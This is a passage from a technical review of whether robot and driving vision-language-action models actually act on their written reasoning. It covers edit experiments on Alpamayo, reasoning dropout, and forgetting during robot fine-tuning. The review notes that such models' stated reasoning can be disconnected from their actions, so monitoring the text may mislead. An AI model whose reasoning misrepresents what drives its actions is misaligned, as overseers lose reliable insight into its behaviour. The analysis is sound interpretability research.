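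Alpamayo-1.5 did receive reinforcement learning. In Manalu and colleagues' test, the effect of Swap rose from 2.2% of the blanking effect in R1 to 14.5% in version 1.5, and the effect of Negate rose from 3.1% to 18.3%, but agreement with the stated direction didn't improve. Nguyen and colleagues describe R1's responses to inserted text as three to five times weaker, but their tables show a wider range, from about eight times weaker for the false pedestrian and six times for the false car on the urban road to less than two times for the instruction to accelerate.

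The two models differ in more than this last stage of training, contrary to what Manalu and colleagues state. According to NVIDIA, version 1.5 uses the newer Cosmos-Reason2 backbone and can take navigation guidance, and its training data included 3 million reasoning traces. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the stronger backbone and additional data but still credit reinforcement learning with the stronger link. A better backbone or more examples of matching text and motion could also have made the text matter more. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require testing version 1.5 just before and just after that stage. None of these studies tested the newer Alpamayo 2 Super.

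### Why one study found 48.3% consistency

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, tested Alpamayo-R1 on 100 clips from PhysicalAI-AV, with three random seeds per clip. They searched the model's reasoning for action keywords and checked its path against a fixed threshold for each action: a final speed below 0.5 metres per second for a stop, deceleration above 1 metre per second squared for slowing down, and more than 1 metre of sideways movement in the correct direction for a turn. They report a mean consistency of 48.3%.

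The 48.3% mean is hard to interpret because it is lower than all four rates Mayumu and colleagues give for individual actions, which are 62.1% for stopping, 69.0% for decelerating, and 100% for both keeping lane and nudging. Other cases must have lowered it. If each of the 300 outputs scored either 0 or 1, a mean of 48.3% would require 155 zeros, about twice the 78 mismatches they count. The rest might be traces in which the search found no action, but the paper gives no formula. The mean is therefore not evidence that the car's actions contradict its text half the time.

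The rates for individual actions are more useful, but they need careful interpretation. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 7.5 seconds to stop, so it is still moving when its 6.4-second path ends and fails the test even though it is braking as stated. Some of the 37.9% of stated stops that failed may have failed for this reason. The perfect score for nudges seems to conflict with Manalu and colleagues' result of 59 out of 121 for the same model. Mayumu and colleagues don't give their rule for nudges, but if it ignored direction, that could explain the difference.

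The theory also reverses the usual idea of faithful reasoning. It requires I(R; T | X) ≈ 0, where X is the scene, R is the reasoning and T is the trajectory. This means that once the scene is known, the reasoning adds almost no information about the trajectory. Reasoning that has no influence on the trajectory satisfies this condition exactly. A model that sometimes writes "left" and sometimes "right" in the same scene, and always follows what it wrote, would fail it.

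Another test blurred the front camera image and covered a tenth of it. Text and path both changed in 83.4% of 265 cases, which were labeled "faithful". But the image affects both outputs, so both can change without the text affecting the path. The text also changed in 88% of clips when only the random seed did. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who found that Alpamayo-R1's path deviated 5.3 times more when sensor disturbances also changed its text. A change in the text may therefore be a useful warning sign, even if the text doesn't control the car.

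### A scene in which no text changed the path

*Commit2Drive*, a November 2026 paper on driving models, summarises such audits as finding that reasoning is often ungrounded or weakly coupled to the trajectory. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) reach a stronger conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5, that it doesn't use its reasoning at all when it computes the path. In a single scene where the car accelerates straight through a green light, they replaced the model's reasoning with five other texts, which called for caution, emergency braking, fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. None of them visibly changed the path, even when the researchers hid the images, the car's recent motion, or both.

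This partly conflicts with the results of both sets of edits described above. When Chembu and colleagues hid the reasoning and left the other inputs in place, the path stayed the same, as it did when Manalu and colleagues deleted the text. The results differ when the text is present but wrong.

Differences in how the two studies measured the effect could explain much of the gap between their results. Chembu and colleagues judged the effect by eye from plotted paths and give no distances. In Nguyen and colleagues' similar scene, an empty road with a green light, false reports shortened the path by less than 0.4 metres at two seconds, which is hard to see on a plot of a path tens of metres long. The simulator's unfamiliar images may also have made the text more influential there than in Chembu and colleagues' real footage.

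The result with both images and recent motion hidden is harder to accept. The reasoning was then the main source of information about what to do, yet "turn left" and "brake immediately" still gave the same path. One possible cause is that the edits never reached Alpamayo's action expert. It reads the backbone's stored states, so replacing the words without recomputing those states would not affect the path. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed them and checked the result, whereas Chembu and colleagues describe no such check. This is only a conjecture, but it would explain the total lack of response in every condition.

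Another part of the same study also makes it less likely that the model's reasoning and driving are completely disconnected. The researchers gave Alpamayo-1.5 1,000 prompts that described a change to the scene, such as a light turning red. The path stayed essentially the same in 34.0% of cases and changed appropriately in 16.8%. Some of the other changes may have come from the format of the questions, and a prompt isn't a reasoning trace, but the model evidently didn't ignore all text.

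The studies also differ in the manoeuvres they tested. Nguyen and colleagues tested speed, Manalu and colleagues averaged over changes of speed and direction, and two of Chembu and colleagues' five texts called for turns at a junction. A model might slow down for a false warning but not turn where the images show no reason to. No study has yet reported the effects of speed edits and steering edits separately for the same model and scenes.

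The summary in *Commit2Drive* (2026) is therefore reasonable as an average, but the models differ in a way that matters to anyone who monitors or corrects their reasoning text. Correcting ORION's text would be useless or even dangerous, since a warning can make the car speed up. With Alpamayo-1.5, a correction would probably change the car's action in the right direction, though often not by enough, and a false sentence could cause the car to hit a pedestrian.

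## Whether reasoning helps because the policy reads it

Developers often rely on a simpler argument than an editing experiment: the policy performs better with reasoning, so it must use its reasoning to act. The rise from 44% to 66% that Zawalski and colleagues measured on a real arm invites this conclusion. The argument needs three premises:

- Training with reasoning text improves performance.
- The improvement comes from text that the policy has in its context when it acts.
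- That text helps because of what it means.

Training with reasoning usually helps, though results for phone agents were mixed. The other two premises are harder to establish. Zawalski and colleagues had to train their policy to write reasoning, because the small language models inside such policies reason poorly when only prompted. A policy with reasoning therefore differs from one without it in what it learned as well as in what it can read. Lin and colleagues' decide-then-explain policies improved even though they wrote their text after acting, and so had no reasoning to read when choosing an action.

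### Three rival explanations

Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, tested three explanations for the gain that don't require a policy to act on the meaning of its text:

- Better representations: learning to write about object positions and next moves makes the network's internal states more useful for control, whether or not it writes anything later.
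- A training curriculum: text in the training examples makes actions easier to predict at first, and the network later learns to predict them from the image alone.
- Extra computation: more tokens give the network more processing before it acts, even if the tokens mean nothing.

They trained variants of MiniVLA, a robot policy with 1 billion parameters, on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks. The figures below are averages over three versions of the benchmark: the standard one, one with objects in unfamiliar positions, and one that also adds distracting objects. Each policy made 13,500 attempts, so the standard errors are about 0.4 points.

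| Variant | Training | Text at run time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Actions only | None | 67.4% |
| Full reasoning | Text followed by action | Full trace | 76.6% |
| Reasoning dropout | Text followed by action, with some or all of the text removed at random | None | 76.4% |
| Pre-training | Text first, then actions | None | 72.8% |
| Co-training | Text and actions in separate examples, mixed together | None | 69.3% |
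| Scaffolding | As in dropout, but without learning to write the text | None | 70.3% |
| Filler | Meaningless tokens before the action | 100 to 300 filler tokens | 63.4% to 63.9% |

On this benchmark, the dropout policy did as well as the full reasoning policy without generating text, so the improvement didn't require any text at run time.

The other variants help to explain why. Scaffolding and dropout differ only in whether the network learns to write the text, and learning to write it accounts for 6.1 of dropout's 9.0-point gain. That isn't enough by itself, though, since co-training gained only 1.9 points from the same text. Chen and colleagues suspect that a co-trained network learns to write and to act with largely separate parameters. The network seems to benefit most when it learns both to write the text and to predict the action from it. Text that influenced actions during training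 can therefore still benefit a policy that no longer produces any.

The filler result is evidence against the idea that reasoning helps by adding computation, but it isn't conclusive. The filler tokens are all identical, so they can't pass on the result of an earlier step. In a written trace, each new token goes back into the network, and later steps can build on it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Their experiment shows that extra length doesn't help this small model, but step-by-step computation still might.

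### How much of the gain remains without the text

The results were different on a real robot arm. Chen and colleagues ran 444 trials with versions of OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters. The standard policy succeeded 50.5% of the time, the pre-training version 69.4%, and the full-reasoning version 77.5%. For the dropout condition, they used Zawalski and colleagues' released policy with its reasoning text switched off, which was possible because many of its training examples happened to lack that text. That policy succeeded 60.4% of the time.

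Turning the text on, apparently in the same network, therefore added 17.1 points (standard error about 6). Without it, the arm tended to pick up the wrong object or hit an obstacle, and text describing positions and movements might well prevent both. Chen and colleagues suggest that LIBERO-90 is narrow enough for a network to memorise what its reasoning would contain, whereas the real-robot data cover thousands of tasks.

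The text slowed the policy down, however. The full reasoning policy ran at 1 to 1.2 control steps a second, compared with 3 to 4 for policies without text, even though it had optimised code and a faster processor. On the same hardware as the others, without the optimisation, it ran at only 0.3 to 0.5.

Yin and colleagues ran a similar control for DeepThinkVLA. They removed reasoning from every stage of training and from run time, but kept the same action decoder and reinforcement learning. This version's success rate on LIBERO was 93.8%, compared with 97.0% for the full model, and they credit the 3.2-point difference to the reasoning pathway. But when they trained the model with reasoning and replaced the reasoning text with placeholders at run time, it still reached 96.5%.

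| Policy and test | Trained without text | Trained with text, text off | Trained with text, text on | Share of gain left with text off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA, LIBERO-90 | 67.4% | 76.4% | 76.6% | 98% |
| OpenVLA, real arm | 50.5% | 60.4% | 77.5% | 37% |
| DeepThinkVLA, LIBERO | 93.8% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 84% |

For DeepThinkVLA, the text mattered more on long tasks, where masking it removed 2.6 of the 6.0 points gained.

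Some developers now design policies from the start to act without writing out their reasoning. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) presents ERVLA, which learns from reasoning text for 978,743 recorded trajectories but writes none when it acts. It succeeded on 86.9% of LIBERO-Plus attempts, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without reasoning. Since ERVLA has no reasoning text to read when it acts, reading such text can't explain the 16-point gain.

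The share of the gain that remains without text doesn't measure how much the policy uses text when it has some. A policy may follow a trace when it has one and rely on the image when it doesn't, as in Zhao and colleagues' "or" case. Yin and colleagues propose this to explain why placeholders barely lowered DeepThinkVLA's success on LIBERO, while randomly generated text cut it from 96.8% to 85.1%. On the Goal suite, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, random text cut success from 96.8% to 60.2%. That drop is consistent with the large effect of renaming objects on the same suite, but it is harder to reconcile with Karnik and colleagues' test, in which gibberish did no harm.

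### Did reinforcement learning make the text matter more?

Yin and colleagues argue that imitation teaches a policy to write plausible text that has no influence on its actions, and that rewarding task success then connects the text to the actions. Their main evidence comes from a simulation in which they changed the limits of the robot arm's joints, so that it had to carry out familiar plans with unfamiliar movements. They compared their reasoning model, DeepThinkVLA, with π0-FAST, the non-reasoning model they had built it from.

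| Model | Text at run time | Normal success | Success with changed limits | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | None | 85.5% | 53.9% | 31.6 |
| DeepThinkVLA, imitation only | Full | 96.8% | 64.8% | 32.0 |
| DeepThinkVLA, imitation only | Masked | 96.4% | 60.5% | 35.9 |
| DeepThinkVLA, after reinforcement learning | Full | 97.0% | 72.6% | 24.4 |
| DeepThinkVLA, after reinforcement learning | Masked | 96.5% | 68.8% | 27.7 |

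Imitation alone left the model about as fragile as one that doesn't reason, with a drop of 32.0 points compared with 31.6. Reinforcement learning reduced the drop by 7.6 points, to 24.4, but masking the reasoning text reversed 3.3 points of that improvement. This suggests that slightly less than half of the improvement depends on having the text at run time.

The masked results for the imitation-only model undermine this account. Masking the text widened that model's drop by 3.9 points, compared with 3.3 points after reinforcement learning, so the text was already about as useful before reinforcement learning as after it. Under the changed limits, reinforcement learning raised success by 7.8 points with the text and 8.3 points without it. It made the policy more robust, but there is no sign that it made the text more important.

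The similar drops of 32.0 and 31.6 points don't show that the imitation-only model ignored its text either. That model also has a different decoder from π0-FAST, and its success rate under the changed limits was 10.9 points higher. The control without reasoning would be a better comparison, but Yin and colleagues report its results only under normal conditions.

### When reasoning makes a policy worse

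Yin and colleagues also claim that reasoning helps only if the model generates text token by token but generates its action numbers in parallel. They base this on the 4.2-point fall in success when π0-FAST generated both in a single stream. The claim is too strong as a general rule, because Zawalski and colleagues' policy and Chen and colleagues' full reasoning policy both use a single stream and improved with reasoning.

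Almost all of the fall came from the Goal suite, where success dropped from 88.6% to 74.6%. Success on the long tasks rose slightly. If the policy depends on its text mainly to identify the task, mistakes in the text should do the most damage on Goal, so the fall may mean that the policy was acting on faulty reasoning. Interference between learning to write and learning to act could also explain the fall. Supplying correct text at run time would help distinguish these explanations.

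*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought* reports a different failure with a similar explanation. A single-stream model gained slightly on LIBERO when its developers first trained it on one extra set of robot recordings with reasoning text. With four such sets, it lost 1.6 to 2.4 points, depending on the suite. It lost 2.2 to 3.6 points on VLABench, a harder manipulation benchmark that tests common sense and unfamiliar objects. The developers blame errors in the automatically generated text, which carry over into the action tokens that follow. If they are right, the extra text hurt performance because the policy's actions depended on it.

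### Driving models that hardly need the scene

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, that reasoning in driving models is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the planned path. To test it, the researchers built about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each example after seeing the path the human driver took. The models received camera images and text describing the car's current motion, recent positions and navigation goal. The researchers call these text inputs priors.

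They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different combinations of these inputs. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and cover a three-second path.

| Inputs and reasoning in training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, priors and reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images and priors | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Priors only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images, priors without recent positions, and reasoning | 82.8 | 87.9 |
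| Images and reasoning | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Removing the reasoning made no difference, and neither did also removing the cameras. A model can evidently score well over three seconds by extending the car's recent motion. These results show that this model didn't need reasoning for this benchmark, but they are weak evidence about driving that depends on the scene. The main comparison also lacks a model trained on images alone, which would be needed to test whether reasoning helps without the priors.

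Manalu and colleagues object that such comparisons don't change the meaning of the text while keeping the model fixed. Song and colleagues do report one test that does this, in which they replaced the stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene. The closed-loop score barely moved, from 92.4 to 92.2. But the score is coarse. The open-loop version, for example, counts paths several metres from the human driver's as acceptable. In Manalu and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of edit moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by about half a metre on average, and a shift of that size could easily have little effect on Song and colleagues' score. Replacing the camera images with a contradictory scene had no more effect than replacing the decision.

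A different test gives stronger evidence of a bypass. Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent positions, so that a merge from the left looked like one from the right, without changing the images. In every output they inspected, the text still supported the original direction, but the path went the other way. The recent positions could legitimately affect how a car carries out a turn, but here they determined which way it went, contrary to the text. The policy therefore fails even the weaker condition for faithful reasoning, which requires only that the text determine the manoeuvre.

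Song and colleagues also tried GRPO with rewards for position, speed and output format, and the closed-loop score fell slightly, to 91.7. They take this as evidence that reinforcement learning can't repair the link between reasoning and planning. But none of the rewards depended on whether the path matched the text, so the experiment doesn't test rewards designed to repair that link.

### Which content helps

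The effect of reasoning depends on what it describes, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come merely from adding text. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought* tested individual kinds of statement on VLABench with a single-stream model that succeeded 19.0% of the time without reasoning. Describing the next movement raised success by 4.1 percentage points, and giving the gripper's future path through the image raised it by 4.8. Goals, plans, sub-tasks and explanations each lowered success by about a point when used alone, and boxes around objects lowered it by 1.4. Using all of them together raised success by 8.2 points, so the more abstract statements seem to help when they come with concrete directions.

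Ganai, Luo and colleagues, in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, let a model select its own training text. For each recorded action a, the model proposes several traces z that contain different kinds of statement, and weights each by

w(z) = p(z, a | o) / q(z | o, a)

Here p is the probability that the model writes the trace and then takes the recorded action, and q is the probability that it writes the same trace when shown that action. The method samples one trace according to these weights and trains a new policy on the result. On average, this sampling favours statements that bring the model's predicted actions closer to the recorded ones.

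On LIBERO-90, selection cut the reasoning text from 257 tokens to 129, and success rose slightly, from 78.6% to 79.5%. The method mostly kept movements, sub-tasks and gripper positions, and discarded lists of visible objects and long explanations. As a check, the researchers added subjective remarks about the weather to the reasoning for walking and wheeled robots, and the method removed these remarks more often than anything else.

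Training on the selected text also helped policies that wrote no reasoning at run time. In 117 attempts per policy on a real arm, the average success rate across the nine tasks was 53% for the policy trained without reasoning, 63% for the one trained on all the text, and 80% for the one trained on selected text. When the policies did write reasoning, Ganai and colleagues found that long traces delayed the arm so much that objects often slipped from its grip. The length of the text alone can therefore harm performance.

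Both studies find movement statements useful, but this is partly a result of how the data was made. For the real arm, Ganai and colleagues reused Zawalski and colleagues' movement labels, which came from the recorded motion and so were bound to predict it. That predictive link doesn't show that a trained policy uses the statements when it acts.

### From useful to faithful

A performance gain is evidence about whether reasoning is faithful only if it comes from changing the text at run time while the network stays fixed. Chen and colleagues' 17-point gain on the real arm comes closest to meeting this condition. The arm's actions probably depended on having a trace, but they didn't test false or irrelevant traces there, so the gain doesn't show that the trace's meaning mattered. The lack of a gain is also weak evidence that a policy ignores its text. DeepThinkVLA did almost as well with its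 text masked, but random text lowered its score by nearly 12 points.

Usefulness and faithfulness can also conflict. Reasoning dropout keeps much of the benefit of reasoning and makes the policy several times faster, but it does this by training the network to choose actions from the image and instruction alone. A faithful policy should not be able to bypass its reasoning in this way. If a developer turns the reasoning text back on so that people can monitor the robot, the policy may still choose actions without using it.

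## How training on robot actions erodes pretrained reasoning

Training on robot actions can weaken a model's reasoning text even if the developer leaves it switched on. Fine-tuning starts from a vision-language model that can already describe a scene and suggest a next step, and it changes the same weights the model uses to do this. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested two robot policies, OpenVLA and Zawalski and colleagues' reasoning variant of it, on 12 standard tests of questions about images. Prismatic, the vision-language model behind both policies, scored 38.8 on MMStar, a multiple-choice test, and 42.5 on TextVQA, which asks about writing in pictures. Both policies scored zero on these two tests.

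### What the model can do before robot training

Internet text and images contain many descriptions of where things are, so a pretrained model already links the word "left" to a side of the picture and can complete "move forward by" with a sensible distance. Hancock and colleagues measured the probabilities that Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, assigned to robot actions before any robot training. It assigned much higher probabilities to actions written in ordinary words and digits than to actions written in special tokens. This difference is partly expected, because developers usually choose the least likely tokens in the vocabulary to represent actions. A probable phrase may also be wrong for the scene.

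The pretrained model lacks a link from "left" to the motor commands of a particular arm. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) froze a pretrained model and trained only a new action expert on top of it, and the result scored 0% on real-robot tasks. Fine-tuning therefore has to build that link, and doing so can damage other parts of the path from thought to motion.

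In one of Hancock and colleagues' tasks, a robot has to pick up the item above a picture of the cartoon character Ash Ketchum. It could fail in three ways, and only the third breaks the link between a stated step and a motion. The policy may have lost reasoning ability, so that it no longer recognises the character or can't work out what the instruction requires. It may lose visual detail because the picture is a blur at the resolution it uses. Or it may correctly write "pick up the carrot" and then reach for the eggplant.

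### What a score of zero means

Question-answering scores are the usual evidence of forgetting, but they can exaggerate it. Guessing on MMStar would earn about 25%, so a policy that scores zero has probably stopped giving usable answers, regardless of how much knowledge it retains. OpenVLA also scored 0 on the English version of another test, MMBench, but 43.0 on the Chinese version. Unless the table contains an error, lost knowledge alone can't explain the English score. The same caution applies to *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), which reports that robot-only training cut Qwen3-VL's score from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, a test with yes-or-no questions about which objects are in an image.

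Some of the loss seems real. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) found that PaliGemma, a small Google model, correctly answered about 54% of general questions about images. Two robot policies built on it, π0-FAST and π0.5, correctly answered only 9.9% and 8.2%, and their descriptions of scenes were fragmentary or incoherent. However, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) calls the evidence thin on whether web knowledge survives action training.

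Aissi and colleagues also showed that a policy can act well without losing so much language. They subtracted the original weights of each layer from the fine-tuned ones, split the difference into separate components, and learned how much of each component to keep:

merged weights = original weights + Σₖ αₖ · componentₖ, with each αₖ between 0 and 1

For π0.5, this raised the question-answering score to 48.7%, while average success on three LIBERO suites fell only slightly, from 91.3% to 90.2%. Much of the weight change that harmed language ability was therefore unnecessary for these tasks. Because the method restores original weights, the result doesn't show that the knowledge had survived in the policy. The experiment also didn't test whether the merged model's actions follow its text.

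A near-zero score on question-answering tests is also weak evidence of whether a policy's reasoning text affects its actions. Zawalski and colleagues' policy fails almost all of these tests, yet it performed better with its reasoning text than without it, and human corrections to that text helped too.

### Why imitation does damage

One cause is that action outputs look very different from the data the model was pretrained on. A sequence such as "4 12 98 3 0 0" has little of the structure of a sentence, and training must make tokens likely that the model almost never produced before. A separate action expert avoids these tokens but starts from random weights, so the training signals it initially sends back into the backbone partly reflect its own untrained state.

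The action loss may also push the backbone in an unusually narrow set of directions. Singh (2026), in *AEGIS*, compared the gradients (the weight changes that a loss calls for) from answering questions and from predicting motion. If σᵢ is the strength of the gradient along its i-th strongest direction, the share carried by the top k directions is

κₖ = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (sum of all σᵢ²)

In a middle layer of PaliGemma 2, the top 20 directions accounted for about 38% of the question-answering gradient and over 92% of the motion gradient. This difference makes sense because a motion command has seven numbers, while the model's vocabulary has 257,000 tokens. Singh argues that the concentrated updates overwrite broader knowledge. After 1,500 training steps, the loss on held-out questions had roughly doubled, but accuracy on a harder test had fallen only from 60.15% to 57.36%. The drop may have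 been so small because the training was short and the image encoder was frozen. Concentration alone doesn't prove harm, since a narrow update could fall in directions that language hardly uses.

π0-FAST's question-answering ability also collapsed, even though the model outputs actions as tokens and has no action expert. Gradients from an action expert therefore can't fully explain the collapse.

Fine-tuning every weight lets the action loss overwrite more of what the model learned in pretraining. *VLA-GSE* (2026) cites evidence that full fine-tuning caused forgetting in OpenVLA's image encoders, especially DINO-v2, so it can damage the model's grasp of visual detail as well as language. The best amount to update seems to depend on the data. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that full updates on a small dataset caused severe forgetting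 in GR00T-N1.6, an NVIDIA robot model, but gave better results on CALVIN, a benchmark of tasks done in sequence.

Small, repetitive datasets can also teach a policy to link a word to a movement instead of to its meaning. The same researchers built a test called BeTTER, in which a robot chooses between two objects. In training, the instruction to take the red object always went with a downward movement. When the red object was moved to the top, GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly in only 5% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, apparently because it had learned "red" as "move down". It scored 100% on "top" and "bottom" in the other layout.

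For this test, the researchers had frozen GR00T-N1.6's image encoder and language model to prevent forgetting. They trained only the connecting layers and the action head, so the false link between "red" and "down" must have formed there. Earlier robot training may have already weakened the frozen parts, but freezing them did not stop the policy from learning a false link between a word and a motion. The word came from the instruction, not the policy's own reasoning, but nothing obvious would prevent a similar link from forming with words in a written reasoning step.

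*Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) looks more directly at the link between reasoning and action. It tracks π0's internal states for actions throughout fine-tuning and finds that training on actions alone gradually erodes their grouping by intention. Policies that kept more of this grouping coped better with unfamiliar conditions, and individual attempts were more likely to succeed. These are associations, and the study's probes don't show whether changing a sentence would change the robot's movement.

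Training that rewards only outcomes can also weaken reasoning, through a different mechanism. Driving models can get worse at answering causal questions after they learn to drive.

### How much of the loss comes from robot training?

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning* is one of the few attempts to divide the loss of pretrained reasoning into steps. The researchers started with InternVL-3.5, a general vision-language model, and gradually made it more like a robot policy. EmbSpatial tests understanding of spatial relations, RefSpatial tests pointing to places in an image, and EgoPlan-Bench2 tests planning the next step.

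| Model | EmbSpatial | RefSpatial | EgoPlan-Bench2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 74.96 | 27.50 | 40.80 |
| 4 billion parameters | 72.08 | 23.00 | 36.83 |
| 2 billion parameters | 60.19 | 6.00 | 33.38 |
| 2 billion, after training on robot and vision-language data | 57.47 | 29.50 | 31.95 |
| The same model, with one 224-pixel image | 52.42 | 7.50 | 31.95 |

Planning scores fell by 8.85 points, of which 7.42 came from using a smaller model and only 1.43 from training. Pointing scores improved greatly with training, probably because the data included more than 7 million examples about locating things in images. Nearly all of that gain disappeared when the model received a single small image, which robots often use to save time, instead of several sharp patches. Developers could therefore lose the visual detail that reasoning needs even if they kept all the weights intact.

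These figures are weak evidence about the effect of imitation alone, because the trained model always received vision-language data alongside the robot data. The last two EgoPlan-Bench2 results are also identical, both overall and in each of the test's four categories. That would be a surprising coincidence after such a large change to the images, and it may be a copying error, so the table doesn't establish whether low resolution harms planning.

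Another experiment in the study suggests why developers may overlook the damage. Policies averaged 97.4% on LIBERO with no extra pretraining, 96.25% after pretraining on robot data, and 97.2% after pretraining on a mixture of robot and vision-language data. On CALVIN, in surroundings absent from the training data, they completed an average of 3.67, 3.86 and 4.09 tasks in a row, respectively, out of five. The mixture seems to help in unfamiliar scenes, though that version also used 50% more processors for the same number of steps.

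### Writing actions as text

VLM2VLA, Hancock and colleagues' policy, keeps robot data close to ordinary language. At each step, the model first names a sub-task l, then writes a motion plan m such as "move down and slightly forward", and finally writes the action a as a list of ordinary numbers:

p(a, m, l | o) = p(l | o) · p(m | l, o) · p(a | m, l, o)

Google's Gemini labelled existing recordings in this form for about $900. Because the data now resemble text that Gemma 3 already handles, small changes to the model are enough. The researchers used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

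W′ = W + BA

VLM2VLA kept over 85% of the original model's question-answering performance. On MMMU, a test of college-level subjects, it scored 42.7, compared with 46.0 for Gemma 3. To separate the effect of the text from that of the adapters, Hancock and colleagues trained an otherwise identical version in which ten rarely used tokens replaced the digits in its actions. That version scored 45.9, so the adapters seem to be the main reason performance was preserved.

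On a real arm, VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of 30 trials of the Ash Ketchum task, and the version with special tokens in 30%. Similar question-answering scores can therefore go with very different success rates. Hancock and colleagues suggest that the special tokens left the model's knowledge disconnected from its actions. They may be right, but the special-token version also had trouble identifying the right object from instructions in other languages, so some of its failures began in the plan. If its Ash Ketchum plans named the right object 90% of the time, 30% success would mean that it carried out about a third of its correct plans, compared with two thirds if they named the right object 45% of the time. The success rate among trials with a correct plan would distinguish these cases.

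Early versions of VLM2VLA often wrote a sensible motion plan and then produced almost no movement. The recordings divided each motion into steps of a few millimetres. Merging these into larger steps, with a threshold of 2.5 centimetres, solved the problem. The reasoning appeared intact, but the link between the planned step and the motion failed because of how the data represented motion.

With this method, one cycle of planning and action took a median of 6.1 seconds, and the policy controls only the gripper's position and opening, not its rotation. *CLAP* (Ishitoya, Siburian and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter form, in which the policy writes a sentence such as "move forward 3 cm, tilt right 1 degree, close gripper", followed by numeric action tokens. A template generates the training sentences from the recorded motion. Although training updated all its weights, the 2-billion-parameter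 policy reached 90.8% on LIBERO and 60% on a real arm, compared with 75.9% and 15% for a policy trained in the same way without the sentence.

Ishitoya and colleagues also trained versions with random words or bare measurements in place of the sentence, and they attribute the gain to the meaning of the language. The sentence gives the size and direction of the coming motion, so training encourages the network to connect the sentence to the action. However, the comparison is again between separately trained networks.

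### Mixing in vision-language data

Co-training mixes questions, captions and similar examples with the robot recordings, so that forgetting how to handle these examples raises the training loss. The results vary widely. π0.5 was co-trained but still did badly in tests by Aissi and colleagues and by Hancock and colleagues, although Hancock and colleagues gave it single images instead of the several camera views it normally takes. In *TwinBrainVLA*, even equal amounts of robot and question-answering data did not prevent the decline. MolmoAct, another co-trained policy, kept much more of its ability on most of Hancock and colleagues' tests.

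The best evidence for co-training in robots comes from a test of instruction following. Driess and colleagues asked a mobile robot to move objects that were absent from its training data into a drawer, and co-training was particularly important for choosing the object named. This shows that knowledge of words can affect the robot's movements, which question-answering scores don't measure, though it doesn't show that the robot follows a step the policy writes for itself.

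*ChatVLA-2* (2025) directly targets the link between reasoning and action. Its developers co-train the whole model, then freeze the backbone and train the action part to follow the model's reasoning. They acknowledge that the model still loses many abilities during training on robot data.

### Blocking the action gradient

Driess and colleagues let the action expert read the backbone but prevent the expert's errors from changing it. In each attention layer, the output for the expert's positions is

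Eₐ = Pₐᵦ · sg(Vᵦ) + Pₐₐ · Vₐ

Here Vᵦ and Vₐ hold information from the backbone and the expert, and the P terms are attention weights. The stop-gradient operator, sg, leaves its input unchanged in the forward pass but blocks the training signal from flowing back. It also applies to the keys used to compute the attention weights. Since a frozen backbone is useless for control, the backbone separately learns to predict the same actions as discrete tokens, while also training on vision-language data. When the robot runs, only the faster expert produces the motion.

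Driess and colleagues measured instruction following by how often robots attempted the task they were given. π0, which doesn't block the gradient, once grasped a piece of rubbish when told to put a spoon in the bin. Blocking the gradient improved instruction following, and π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. Co-training without blocking also produced good instruction following in several tests, so blocking isn't always necessary. The researchers call the result "still far from perfect" and suspect that correlations in the data let the model ignore instructions.

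Their experiments don't test the policy's own reasoning, and the driving results suggest that blocking the action expert's gradient isn't enough to make that reasoning affect the actions. NVIDIA blocks this gradient in Alpamayo-R1, but the model's path hardly changed when Manalu and colleagues replaced its decision with one from another scene.

Newer methods are more selective. Singh estimates which weight changes would restore the backbone's original internal statistics and calls this direction r. If the action gradient g points against r, the method removes only the conflicting part:

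g′ = g − (g · r / ‖r‖²) · r

Singh's method discarded 0.62% of the gradient's energy on average and kept accuracy on the harder question-answering test at 60.23%, compared with 59.61% for stop-gradient and 59.32% for LoRA. Singh didn't run the policy on a robot or in a simulator, so this result covers only question answering. *MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the image encoders close to their original weights and lets the language layers change more, which should protect visual detail in particular.

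*LangForce* (2026) instead uses a training objective that makes actions depend on language, again in the form of the human's instruction. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, and in published examples the model could still hold a conversation when the baseline could not.

### Measuring the link before and after training

These remedies need a test that changes the written step and measures the motion, repeated as training proceeds. VLM2VLA's format makes this unusually easy, because the untrained Gemma 3 can already answer in the same form. A researcher could choose images with an object within reach on each side, insert "move left" or "move right" as the motion plan, and calculate

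S = P(arm goes left | do(plan = "move left"), o) − P(arm goes left | do(plan = "move right"), o)

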